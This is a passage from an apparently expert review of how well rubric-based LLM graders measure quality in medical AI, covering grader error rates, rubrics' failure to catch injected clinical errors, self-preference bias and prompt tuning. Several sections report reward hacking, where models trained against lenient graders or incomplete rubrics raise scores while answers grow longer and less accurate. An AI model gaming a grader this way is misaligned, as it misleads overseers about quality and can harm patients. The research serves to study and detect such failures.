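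Small losses like these can matter when two versions are close in quality. If the example grader's true-pass rate fell by 3 points on a version with 80% good outputs, the score would drop by 2.4 points, enough to hide a true improvement of 4 points. But Singh and colleagues measured which of two answers a grader preferred, so their results don't show whether a yes/no grader would reject more good answers or accept more bad ones. Accepting more bad ones would make the new version look better than it is.

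The study by Zheng and colleagues is closer to rubric grading, and its results are more encouraging. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on physicians' verdicts about answers from 12 models, then tested it on answers from 11 others. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages how well a grader identifies met and unmet criteria (1 is perfect). Against the two groups of physicians, the trained grader scored 0.844 and 0.808, up from 0.782 and 0.771 before training. GPT-5.1 scored 0.779 and 0.738. The gains from training therefore carried over to models whose answers were not in the training data.

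However, these averages over 11 models could hide errors that favour some models over others. The trained grader and GPT-5.1 put 10 of the 55 pairs of models in opposite orders, so at least one of them must judge some models differently than physicians would, unless physicians themselves disagree about the order.

The physicians' own agreement also varied with the model they were judging, from 0.837 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.706 for Kimi K2.5. Zheng and colleagues found that disagreements often involved answers that were broadly sound but left details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. If a new version of a system writes this way, the physicians' labels would be less consistent, which could change a grader's measured error rates even if the grader behaves as before.

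### How many expert labels can a grader save?

If a team can't assume constant error rates, it needs new human labels for each version. Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader can at best halve the number of labels needed if it agrees with the true labels no more often than the system under test succeeds at its task. This limit holds however many outputs the grader scores and whichever unbiased method the team uses.

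The proof depends on ρ, the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the true ones. The best possible saving is a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), so a grader with zero correlation saves nothing. When the grader is no better than the system it grades, ρ² can't exceed 0.5. High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation, because much of the agreement can come from chance.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, the saving from yes/no verdicts exceeded a factor of two only when strong models graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the grader express its confidence increased the saving somewhat, but it stayed below a factor of two when the tested system was stronger than the grader.

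Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that the limit doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing the task. Expert rubrics are meant to make judging that easy, and the *ClinConsensus* figures suggest that they partly succeed. GPT-5.1 agreed with the physicians on about 75% to 78% of criteria, while the models under test satisfied 51% to 54%, so a saving of more than half was possible in principle. But the same figures imply a correlation of only 0.5 to 0.6 between GPT-5.1's grades and the physicians'. With unlimited grading by GPT-5.1, each physician label would therefore be as informative as about 1.4 or 1.5 labels without it. That estimate is for single criteria averaged over all the models, and the saving for whole rubric scores could differ.

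The large savings from LLM graders thus depend on their error rates staying constant between versions, and checking that requires many expert labels. In the worked example, a fall in the true-pass rate from 0.9 to 0.8 reversed the result. To detect that fall, experts would need to find about 200 good outputs from each version, which means labelling about 280 outputs from the old version, where 70% are good, and 250 from the new one, where 80% are good. About 290 expert labels per version would have been enough to detect the 10-point improvement directly, and far fewer might have been enough if both versions had been run on the same cases.

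## Which changes in quality do rubric scores miss?

A grader's error rates show how much of a quality difference its scores reflect on average, but not which kinds of change they reflect. To test this, researchers damage a copy of an answer in a known way and score it and the original with the same rubric. They don't need experts to compare the two because they already know which is worse. In these experiments, scores usually fell when the damage contradicted a rubric requirement, but often did not change at all when it affected anything else.

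### Negated, deleted and irrelevant sentences

In *RubricRobustness* (2026), Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged answers from HealthBench and from WildBench, a benchmark of general questions. They negated sentences, deleted sentences at random, or added irrelevant ones.

Negation lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If the slope is the change in score as the share of negated sentences goes from none to all, negating one sentence in a 20-sentence HealthBench answer would lower its score by only about 2 points out of 100 on average, even if that sentence gives the dose of a drug. *RubricRobustness* concludes that graders reliably catch reversed meanings, but that may be true only of answers with many negated sentences.

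Irrelevant sentences had less effect. They often had to make up more than 35% of an answer before the score fell by a quarter. Many criteria require only that an answer include certain content, and padding doesn't remove that content. (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls these criteria "presence-based", as opposed to "absence-based" criteria, which penalise errors and unwanted content.) How much padding should lower a score is debatable, but some Hyperscribe users did complain about wordy notes. The required criterion on not repeating the chart should catch that form of padding but not others.

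### Thirteen types of clinical error

In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) added one realistic clinical error at a time to otherwise unchanged answers, because random damage doesn't show whether scores respond to the mistakes that harm patients.

The researchers compiled 13 types of error from published studies of medical AI and revised the list with clinicians. For HealthBench, they had o3 answer 500 questions. Two language models independently decided which types of error could fit each answer, and the researchers kept a type only if both models agreed. A third model wrote the error into the answer without seeing the rubric. A program checked that the edit was small, and a fourth model checked that the error was of the right type, could affect the patient's care and read naturally. The researchers discarded any edit that failed twice.

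One edit damaged an answer about a child's ear infection by replacing the suggested painkillers, such as acetaminophen or ibuprofen, with aspirin. Aspirin can cause a dangerous illness called Reye's syndrome in children.

Twelve reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) checked 117 HealthBench pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of reviews, the reviewer judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management. The two reviewers gave the same answer for 69% of pairs. They disagreed most about fabricated evidence. In one answer about hair transplants, the editing model had attached an invented study to a correct statistic. A physiotherapist thought this would change nothing, while a doctor thought it might make the patient more likely to consent.

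The 80.3% may be a little high. The reviewers saw each edit highlighted, and the researchers didn't include harmless edits to check how often reviewers would call those important too. But these limitations are unlikely to explain why, in every review of a wrong dose, the reviewer said it could change the patient's care.

The researchers scored each original and its damaged copy with the benchmark's rubric and usual grader. They repeated the experiment on HealthBench Professional, which has 525 tasks from clinicians' work and rubrics written by physicians, and on LiveMedBench, which uses real online cases and rubrics generated by a model.

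| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Tie | Damaged copy scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

Ties were the most common result on every benchmark. In nearly all ties, the grader gave both copies the same verdict on every criterion; different verdicts cancelled out in only about 1% of pairs.

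Many of the damaged copy's wins are probably noise. When the researchers graded the HealthBench pairs again on another day, 13% of the outcomes changed. If noise favours each copy equally often, the original also won some pairs by chance, and subtracting the damaged copy's win rate from the original's gives a rough estimate of how often the rubrics detected the error. By that estimate, they caught about one error in five on HealthBench, one in 11 on LiveMedBench and one in 30 on HealthBench Professional.

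HealthBench Professional has about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench, so its criteria are less likely to cover the altered fact. But adding criteria may not help. HealthBench questions with more criteria had fewer ties but no higher AUROC, because the extra criteria also broke ties in favour of the damaged copy. Among pairs that didn't tie, the original scored higher 88% of the time when a question had two to six criteria, and 68% when it had 16 or more.

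### Which errors the rubrics caught

The results varied greatly by type of error. The table's second column gives the share of reviews that judged that the error could change diagnosis or management. The third gives the share of damaged answers for which three language models found no criteria about the altered content, not counting the generic criteria that HealthBench shares between questions.

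| Error on HealthBench | Could change care | No relevant criterion | Original scored higher | Tie | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage (advising a patient to wait when care is urgent) | 100% | 24% | 73% | 24% | 0.846 |
| Wrong treatment | 94% | 45% | 61% | 34% | 0.774 |
| Missed contraindication | 94% | 47% | 57% | 39% | 0.761 |
| Over-triage (urging emergency care needlessly) | 72% | 47% | 47% | 42% | 0.675 |
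| Omitted step or safeguard | 94% | 35% | 34% | 56% | 0.615 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 78% | 41% | 31% | 56% | 0.593 |
| Overgeneralisation | 67% | 64% | 20% | 70% | 0.552 |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 72% | 20% | 69% | 0.541 |
| Overconfidence | 67% | 79% | 18% | 73% | 0.541 |
| Unsupported extra diagnosis | 72% | 80% | 19% | 67% | 0.524 |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 88% | 16% | 72% | 0.518 |
| Fabricated evidence | 50% | 95% | 19% | 66% | 0.516 |

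(The table leaves out the thirteenth type, failing to ask for needed information, because it had only six pairs.)

The severity of an error had little effect on whether the rubric caught it. Reviewers unanimously judged that wrong doses and wrong thresholds could change care, yet the rubric scores for those pairs were close to chance. Coverage, meaning whether any criterion concerns the altered content, predicts detection much better. Ranking the 12 types by coverage gives an order similar to ranking them by AUROC (Kendall's tau = 0.80).

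Rubric scores are likely to miss errors that the rubric's writer couldn't foresee. A physician can foresee that an answer about chest pain should send the patient to hospital, and can write a criterion that advice to wait would fail. But the physician can't list every dose, cut-off and blood-pressure target that an answer might mention, or every study that a model might invent.

The error types ranked in a similar order on LiveMedBench. On HealthBench Professional, the rubrics detected only three error types more often than chance would predict: missed contraindications, wrong treatments and omissions. The highest AUROC among these was 0.604.

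### When a relevant criterion doesn't help

The rubrics covered omissions and wrong diagnoses fairly well, but the AUROCs for these changes were only about 0.6, so coverage alone isn't enough to detect a change. Farrow and colleagues also found that individual criteria had an AUROC of 0.609 if they concerned the altered content, 0.541 if they were generic and 0.508 otherwise. Even a relevant criterion usually received the same verdict on both copies.

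Rubric scores can miss an error when a criterion covers the right subject but doesn't specify the fact that changed. For example, a criterion that requires a particular drug counts as relevant to an error in that drug's dose. But if the criterion doesn't specify the dose, an answer that recommends a hundred times too much still satisfies it.

The grader can also misread a criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples from research and coding tasks. In one, the grader passed a table entry that lacked the fields the criterion required, because the entry contained other information about the study. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly failed an answer that described the right software filters but didn't explicitly call them a necessary safeguard.

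*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with HealthBench criteria and a small grader, Qwen2.5-7B. Another model wrote two answers for each criterion, one meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The grader judged both answers correctly in 37.7% of the 493 pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44.4% and got both wrong in 17.8%. It passed 59% of the answers meant to satisfy a criterion and 40% of those meant to violate it, so Youden's J, the difference between these two rates, was only 0.2.

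A second experiment kept the answers fixed and reversed the criteria. The grader's verdict flipped as expected for 16.8% of answers from Gemma, a small Google model, and 32.2% of answers from Llama. These figures probably make the grader look worse than it is. In most of the other cases, it judged that the answer violated both the criterion and its reverse, which can be correct. If a criterion asks for advice to rest and its reverse asks for advice to exercise, an answer that mentions neither violates both.

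The researchers also trained a program to predict the grader's verdicts from the text of the criteria alone, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 88%, where guessing would give 50%. They suspect the wording of the criteria influences the grader. But some criteria are harder to meet than others, so even a perfect grader's verdicts would be partly predictable. In either case, criteria that nearly every answer passes or fails do little to distinguish one version of a system from another.

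A rubric score can therefore reflect a change in quality only if some criterion covers the fact that changed and the grader applies that criterion correctly. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of stress tests for graders, rewrites answers so that they clearly violate the rubric. Because every change matches a criterion, this tests only whether the grader applies the criterion correctly. Farrow and colleagues did not give their editing model the rubric, so their experiment tests both conditions.

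### Stronger graders and more specific rubrics

Farrow and colleagues had three models grade 2,039 HealthBench pairs to see how much depended on the grader. A different editing model wrote the errors.

| Grader | Original scored higher | Tie | Damaged copy scored higher | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30.8% | 59.9% | 9.3% | 0.608 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39.8% | 51.6% | 8.6% | 0.656 |
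| GLM 5.2 | 40.9% | 42.0% | 17.2% | 0.619 |

Gemini did better than GPT-4.1 on several types of error. For unsupported extra diagnoses, its AUROC was 0.780, compared with 0.512 for GPT-4.1. So the poor results were partly due to using GPT-4.1 as the grader, and today's best models might do better than Gemini. But for wrong thresholds, all three graders had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.55. A stronger grader can apply a vague criterion more intelligently, but the rubric can't help it catch an error that no criterion covers.

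An earlier experiment in the same study varied the rubric as well as the grader. It used 490 pairs of correct and false answers from MedHallu, a set of medical questions based on research abstracts. The table gives the paired AUROC for three kinds of rubric.

| Rubric | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 12 generic criteria for every question | 0.583 | 0.649 | 0.794 |
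| About 8 broad criteria written for each question | 0.626 | 0.658 | 0.669 |
| About 29 criteria per question, mostly specific facts | 0.785 | 0.817 | 0.826 |

Including specific facts in the rubric helped the weakest grader most, because it lacked that information. But tailoring a rubric to the question isn't enough, since GPT-4.1 did worse with the broad tailored criteria than with the generic ones, which explicitly covered medical accuracy.

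The researchers then removed the fact-checking criteria from the most specific rubrics. On the hardest pairs, GPT-4.1's AUROC fell from 0.792 to 0.662 and its rate of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. The removed criteria made up 79% of the total, so some of the extra ties may come from having fewer criteria. Comparing individual criteria gives better evidence. When at least one answer in a pair met a criterion, fact-checking criteria separated the two answers 69% of the time, compared with 32% for other criteria.

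These results are probably close to the best that specific rubrics can achieve, because the model that wrote the rubrics was given the rest of the abstract from which the correct answer came. A much simpler program that only checked whether each answer followed from the same text did almost as well on the hardest pairs. An expert writing a rubric for a new case has no comparable text that covers everything an answer might mention.

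In *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) had language models search medical sources before writing each rubric. They tested the rubrics on near misses, which GPT-4.1 made by adding one clinical error to a good HealthBench answer, such as removing a warning sign or adding false reassurance. GPT-4.1 then compared each near miss with the original answer under each kind of rubric. "Coverage" is the share of the HealthBench physicians' requirements that the rubric included.

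| Rubric | Coverage | Original won | Tie | Paired AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.5% | 78.7% | 0.58 |
| Generic | 4.2% | 27.8% | 70.4% | 0.63 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 40.8% | 30.4% | 68.6% | 0.65 |
| Written after searching medical sources | 50.2% | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0.69 |

The last column is calculated from the wins and ties. The paper reports a much higher AUROC of 0.977 for its best rubrics, but it can't have been calculated with ties counted as half a win.

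The new rubrics were the best of the four, but they still missed most of the errors. GPT-4o's rubric included nearly ten times as many of the physicians' requirements as the generic one, yet the original won only 2.6 points more often with it. A rubric can therefore match much more of what experts would ask for without covering many more of the mistakes a system might make. The test did not include the physicians' own rubrics, and no clinicians confirmed that the near misses were harmful.

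### Two repairs and their false alarms

Farrow and colleagues tried two ways to catch the errors that rubrics missed. They first turned each of the 13 error types into a criterion that deducted 7 points. With GPT-4.1 as the grader, these criteria caught 90.6% of fabricated evidence, 86.4% of over-triage and 61.8% of wrong treatments. The criteria caught only 30.8% of wrong doses, 16.7% of wrong thresholds and 2.2% of omissions.

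The grader often marked real studies as fabricated. When the researchers replaced the invented studies in the damaged copies with real ones, it marked 29 of 30 recent studies and 8 of 10 older ones as fabricated, in one case on the grounds that 2026 was in the future. The original answers barely tested for this error because they lacked the extra citations in the damaged copies. On those originals, the grader applied the criterion on failing to ask for information to about 45% of answers and each of the other criteria to fewer than 2%.

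If a new version began supporting its advice with real, recent research, a grader using this criterion would probably deduct points for fabrication. A team comparing versions could then mistake the improvement for a decline.

The second repair checked answers against outside sources. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched Google for each one and decided whether the results supported it. The researchers tried this on 380 pairs that had tied under the HealthBench rubrics, excluding pairs whose error only removed text. The check flagged the injected error in about 78% of pairs, but it also flagged the corresponding original text in 55%. If the original text was correct, Youden's J is about 0.22. The true figure could be higher, since nobody verified the originals and some of the flags on them may have been right. When the injected error was a wrong threshold, the check barely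 distinguished it from the original text, flagging 61% of the errors and 53% of the originals.

Checking claims against a medical database might give fewer false alarms than checking them with Google. The researchers considered a method that does this, but it split each answer into about 170 claims, and checking them all would have exceeded their budget.

### What this means for comparing versions

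Each pair can also represent a repair, where the damaged copy is the old version's answer and the original is the new version's. Suppose the old version gives a wrong dose in 50 of 1,000 answers and the new version never does. At the rates for wrong doses on HealthBench, the new version would score higher on about 10 of those 50 and lower on 6. Noise in the other 950 cases would easily hide a difference that small, so the two versions would appear equal. If the repair instead eliminated under-triage in 50 answers, the new version would score higher on about 36 of them and lower on 2.

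A release that removes rare errors nobody foresaw can therefore get the same score as its predecessor, even if it is much safer, and a release that introduces such errors can pass the same test. On HealthBench Professional, even an error in every answer would be hard to detect. The version with the errors would score lower than the original on about 32 of 452 cases and higher on 17, a difference only just distinguishable from chance.

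Rubric scores may get worse at detecting errors as a product improves. Farrow and colleagues put errors into answers from three models and graded them with the same rubrics. Before the errors were added, OpenBioLLM-70B scored 0.185 on HealthBench, Kimi K3 scored 0.534 and o3 scored 0.607. The AUROC for detecting the errors was 0.664 for OpenBioLLM, 0.621 for Kimi and 0.608 for o3. The gap between Kimi and o3 could be chance, but errors were clearly easier to detect in OpenBioLLM's answers than in o3's. Answer length explains some of this difference, since o3 wrote more than twice as much as OpenBioLLM and the grader caught fewer errors in long answers.

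These experiments can't show how often rubric scores miss real changes between releases, because those changes differ from injected errors. A new version usually changes many parts of many answers at once. If a better model gets more doses right, it probably also chooses better treatments and recognises more emergencies, so the score may rise even if no criterion mentions a dose. That could have happened when Hyperscribe switched to newer models. A narrow repair, such as a new check on doses, is less likely to bring other improvements that the rubric covers.

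The overall figures also depend on the mix of errors. The researchers added each type of error wherever it fitted, so fabricated evidence accounts for 23% of the HealthBench pairs. A real product will have its own mix, so a team will learn more from the results for each error type than from the overall AUROC of 0.599.

Some expert rubrics may also have better coverage than HealthBench's. For example, the clinicians who wrote Hyperscribe's rubrics could target mistakes they had seen in its notes. This should help the rubrics show whether a later version has fixed those mistakes, but it doesn't help them detect new ones.

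## Can rubric scores rise when quality does not?

If a rubric has no criterion for drug doses, a new version of the system can gain points while the doses it recommends get worse, as long as it improves on something the rubric covers. This becomes more likely when a team uses the score to choose between versions, because the team keeps changes that raise the score, even if they don't improve the system.

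Suppose a team's rubrics list facts that a good answer should contain. The current version of the system gives short, accurate answers that include 6 of every 10 required facts. The team tries several new prompts, and the highest-scoring one makes the system list every possible cause and warning. Its answers include 8 of every 10 required facts, but each also contains two false statements and a page of unnecessary advice. No criterion penalizes those faults, so the score rises from 60% to 80%, and the team builds its next version on that prompt.

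Scores can also rise without an improvement in quality because of how the grader applies the rubric. If it passes a criterion whenever an answer mentions the right topic, the team will end up choosing prompts that produce vague mentions of many topics.

Rubric scores can rise when quality does not, which researchers call reward hacking. Early on, score and quality often rise together because real improvements also earn points. As those improvements run out, more of the remaining score gains come from gaps in the rubric and mistakes by the grader. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes 2023 research showing that training a language model to score well on an automatic scorer eventually lowers its score on a more reliable one.

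### Training against a lenient grader

The most detailed evidence on rubrics comes from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, a grader scored them against a rubric, and training made the model more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Checkpoints, the copies saved during training, are successive versions of the same model.

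The researchers used a lenient grader, GPT-4o-mini, in some training runs and a more accurate one, gpt-oss-120b, in others. They then rescored the checkpoints' answers with a stricter panel of three leading models from different companies. The panel used the same rubrics, so any gap between its score and the training score must come from the graders.

With the lenient grader, the training score kept rising until the end or nearly the end of training. The panel's score rose much less and levelled off about halfway through. The table shows the medical runs. Its HealthBench columns are a separate check that uses 1,000 conversations, physicians' rubrics and GPT-4.1 as the grader.

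| Training step | Panel's score (lenient training grader) | HealthBench (lenient training grader) | HealthBench (accurate training grader) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

After step 200, the model trained with the lenient grader lost about a fifth of its HealthBench gain. (The paper reports 25%, but its figures give 19%.) These declines are small, and the researchers ran each set-up only once. The clearer result is that the training score kept rising for hundreds of steps after the other two had stopped.

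Mahmoud and colleagues also looked at the criteria that the model newly passed at each checkpoint. With the lenient grader, the share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the accurate grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Two larger models trained with the lenient grader showed the same rise as the small one.

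The wrongly passed criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In the first, the answer met only part of the criterion, such as listing two symptoms when the criterion required three. In the second, the grader gave credit for something the answer didn't state, such as the reason for a recommended test. In the third, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim the criterion required. The accurate grader made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

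An ordinary accuracy test would have given little warning. On a separate set of medical answers labelled by experts, GPT-4o-mini scored 76 for agreement with the experts (macro-F1), gpt-oss-120b scored 80, and the panel members scored 80 to 81. The four-point gap between the two training graders on fixed answers grew large once training began to favour answers that exploited the grader's mistakes. The panel agreed with the experts hardly more than gpt-oss-120b, the more accurate training grader, did, so its verdicts are a useful comparison but not the truth.

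The gap might only mean that the panel was harsher. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also grades each checkpoint twice, argues that a fixed bias in either grader can't make one score rise while the other falls. That is right if the bias is the same for every answer, but a grader that marks down long answers will become harsher as answers get longer, even though its criteria haven't changed. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by giving the grader a known bias, so they know the cause when the scores diverge.

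Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that can be measured without a panel. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely the same model would be to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to satisfy rubrics. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The method requires the model's internal probabilities, which a team using a commercial model often can't get.

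### Training against an incomplete rubric

A better grader doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. To isolate this second cause, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the original medical model and the one trained with the accurate grader. The panel judged the same answers twice, once with the rubric and once without. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% without it.

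The table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, and nearly three times as long. This may be because criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90% of the rubrics' weight, while criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content carried only 9%. By the end of training, the model satisfied 15 percentage points more of the reward criteria and 2 points fewer of the penalty criteria. Its answers contained more false claims, apparently because they contained more claims overall. Checkpoints that met more of the reward criteria produced more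 false claims, but these did not make up a larger share of all claims.

Farrow and colleagues cite this trade of accuracy for completeness alongside their own finding that rubrics miss many clinical errors. If no criterion covers an error, the model loses no points for making it, whether in grading or in training.

The panel's instructions may have exaggerated the decline. Under them, the judges had to pay special attention to false claims, and a list with several mistakes "should score lower than a shorter response that is fully accurate". Before giving an overall score, the judges rated five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, which both suffer in long answers. Doctors might have valued the extra completeness more, but none compared the answers.

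The result was milder on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the rubrics and about 22% of the weight is on avoiding faults. The trained model's score rose from 0.212 to 0.308, but the panel saw no improvement when it judged without the rubric. Among the 718 conversations where the panel had a preference both with and without the rubric, it chose the trained model 68% of the time with the rubric and 43% without. The average overall rating fell slightly, from 4.64 to 4.41.

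*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger split in clinical consultations, where training raised the model's coverage by 5 points but lowered its appropriateness by 28 points, to less than half its starting level. The loss appeared only on criteria that the researchers had kept out of training. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in about two thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in nearly all. A judge from the same model family as the training grader found a smaller loss, so a judge from that family is a weak check.

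### Graders that favour their own model

A score can also rise because a new version writes in a style that the grader rates highly. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) compared a care team's replies to 157 questions from prostate cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic with those of a bot built on GPT-4. Clinicians who didn't know the source rated the team's replies higher for completeness, correctness and clarity, and the bot's higher only for empathy. According to the paper's text, four LLM graders using the same rubric rated the bot higher on all four criteria. If a clinic had replaced the team's replies with the bot's, these graders would have recorded an improvement even though clinicians rated the bot's replies worse on three of the four criteria.

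Hao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 recognised its own writing, but their scores fit a general preference for machine-written text better. GPT-4o scored the bot 1.9 points higher out of 20, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 also scored the bot higher. The paper's reporting on GPT-4 is inconsistent, since a figure caption gives the care team the higher score.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Twelve models answered HealthBench questions, then graded their own and one another's answers against the physicians' criteria. The researchers compared each grader's scores with the majority verdict of five models from different families, adjusting for how generous the grader was overall. GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9, while the Llama 4 models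 showed no strong preference for their own.

Graders didn't always favor other models from the same developer. Gemma 3 4B overrated two larger Gemma models by 6 to 8 points, but GPT-5 underrated gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, by 1.5 points. These figures suggest that if a team grades with GPT-5, switching its product from gpt-oss-120b to GPT-5 would add about 6 points to the product's score even if its quality stayed the same. Switching from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which GPT-5 also overrated, would add less than 3 points. These biases were measured against a vote among models, so their sizes might differ if measured against physicians' judgments.

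Models released in 2026 still rank their own work higher than other models do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight of them answer 620 questions from practising doctors and rank all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote which. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by 1.22 places on average. Removing the rubric made almost no difference to this bias, and revealing which model wrote each answer reduced it only slightly.

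The rubric scores in the same study were less consistent. On a five-point scale, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored its own answers 0.67 points higher than the other models did, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own 0.75 points lower. Terra may be a strict grader, because Ansari and colleagues didn't adjust these scores for each model's overall strictness. They also haven't finished their physician review, so nobody yet knows which rankings doctors would share.

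### What a second grader can rule out

Some gains remain when a different model grades the answers. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed HealthBench's criteria for health-data tasks into 29 general ones. For each question, their system picks the relevant criteria, about 11 on average, and adds them to the model's prompt. They tested this with GPT-5 and had both GPT-4.1 and o3 grade the answers. The table shows how many points GPT-5 gained from the added criteria on each HealthBench dimension.

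| Dimension | Gain with GPT-4.1 as grader | Gain with o3 as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| Context awareness | 27.2 | 26.7 |
| Instruction following | 3.9 | 3.4 |
| Completeness | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Communication | 11.0 | 12.1 |

The close match makes it unlikely that the gains come from a quirk of GPT-4.1, but both graders could share a quirk, since both are OpenAI models. The match also can't show whether the rubric left something out, because both graders used it. In the Scale AI study, judges from three companies rated the trained model favorably when they had the rubric but preferred the original model when they didn't, so adding more graders with the same rubric wouldn't have exposed the problem.

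The prompt also overlaps closely with the test. GPT-5 received 29 criteria distilled from HealthBench, and several still contain grading instructions, such as when to record a criterion as met. The higher scores show that GPT-5 can follow a grading scheme, which may or may not make its answers better for patients.

Yang and colleagues have better evidence than the second grader. Their criteria also raised scores on CSEDB, a Chinese medical benchmark with different questions and a different expert rubric. Training models on the criteria also cut the average answer from 683 tokens (word fragments) to 364. One of the 29 criteria penalises wordiness, which may be why this training avoided the padding seen in the Scale AI study. In one example, the original model turned a parent's account of an ear infection into a clinical note and added examination findings that nobody had reported. The trained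 model left them out and scored 0.82, compared with −0.25 for the original. Most clinicians would presumably agree that the trained model's note was better.

In *InfiMed-ORBIT*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a much bigger gain from training on rubrics modelled on those in HealthBench. A model with only four billion parameters improved its score from 7.0 to 37.3 on the benchmark's hardest questions, where GPT-4.1 scores 13.2. Accuracy rose from 24.1 to 38.1 and completeness from 0.8 to 48.9, but communication quality fell from 57.5 to 42.1. In smaller experiments, the score also improved when a grader from another company supplied the training signal.

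That is evidence against overfitting to one grader, and the rise in accuracy scores seems to conflict with the Scale AI result. But HealthBench can award accuracy points for stating a required fact, so a longer answer can gain points even if it adds errors. It is also hard to believe that such a small model gives medical advice almost three times as good as GPT-4.1's. A physician reviewed a sample of the training criteria and judged 90.7% of them clinically meaningful, but didn't compare the answers from before and after training.

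### Tuning prompts instead of training a model

Most product teams rewrite prompts, run the benchmark and keep the version with the best score, rather than training a model on their rubrics. No study seems to have followed a team through many such rounds and had experts check whether quality rose with the scores, so the risk has to be judged from related evidence.

Trying out prompts should put less pressure on the score than training does. A team may try a few dozen prompts, and its engineers usually read some of the outputs, so they would probably notice if answers tripled in length. A training process compares thousands of answers and has no other information about quality. But engineers can read the rubrics, so they can see which criterion failed and write an instruction to satisfy it, whereas the model in the Scale AI study had to learn what earned points by trial and error.

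In a side experiment, the Scale AI team put each question's criteria into the untrained model's prompt, and the strict panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.75 in medicine and from 0.30 to 0.65 in science. Training with the lenient grader never raised the model's score above 0.38 in medicine or 0.36 in science. The prompt contained most of the answer, so the untrained model scored higher without knowing more. A product can't do this for a new patient, whose case has no rubric, but a team can write general instructions based on what its rubrics usually reward.

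Prompt tuning can also inflate a score by luck. Suppose a team tests ten equally good prompts, and chance moves each average score by about 1 point (one standard error). The highest-scoring prompt will score about 1.5 points too high on average. Retesting that prompt on fresh cases removes this error, but not a gain that comes from fitting the rubrics, because the fresh cases will have the same kind of rubric and the same grader.

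Hyperscribe's scores show no sign of inflation from prompt tuning, since the median stayed flat through the first four versions. The jump at version 5 came from newer models, which Canvas Medical had not trained on its rubrics. But the models' developers may have trained them on other rubrics, and behaviors learned that way can carry over to new ones. The Scale AI model, for example, gained its ten points on HealthBench without training on HealthBench's criteria.

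## Does rewriting the rubric restore its ability to tell versions apart?

When most outputs satisfy every criterion, the obvious remedy is a harder rubric. Researchers have proposed several ways to write one, but few have checked whether it separates two strong outputs better than the old rubric did. The most direct test showed a modest gain. Rewriting the rubric also changes the scale, so a team can't compare scores from before and after without extra work.

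### Why rubrics need revising

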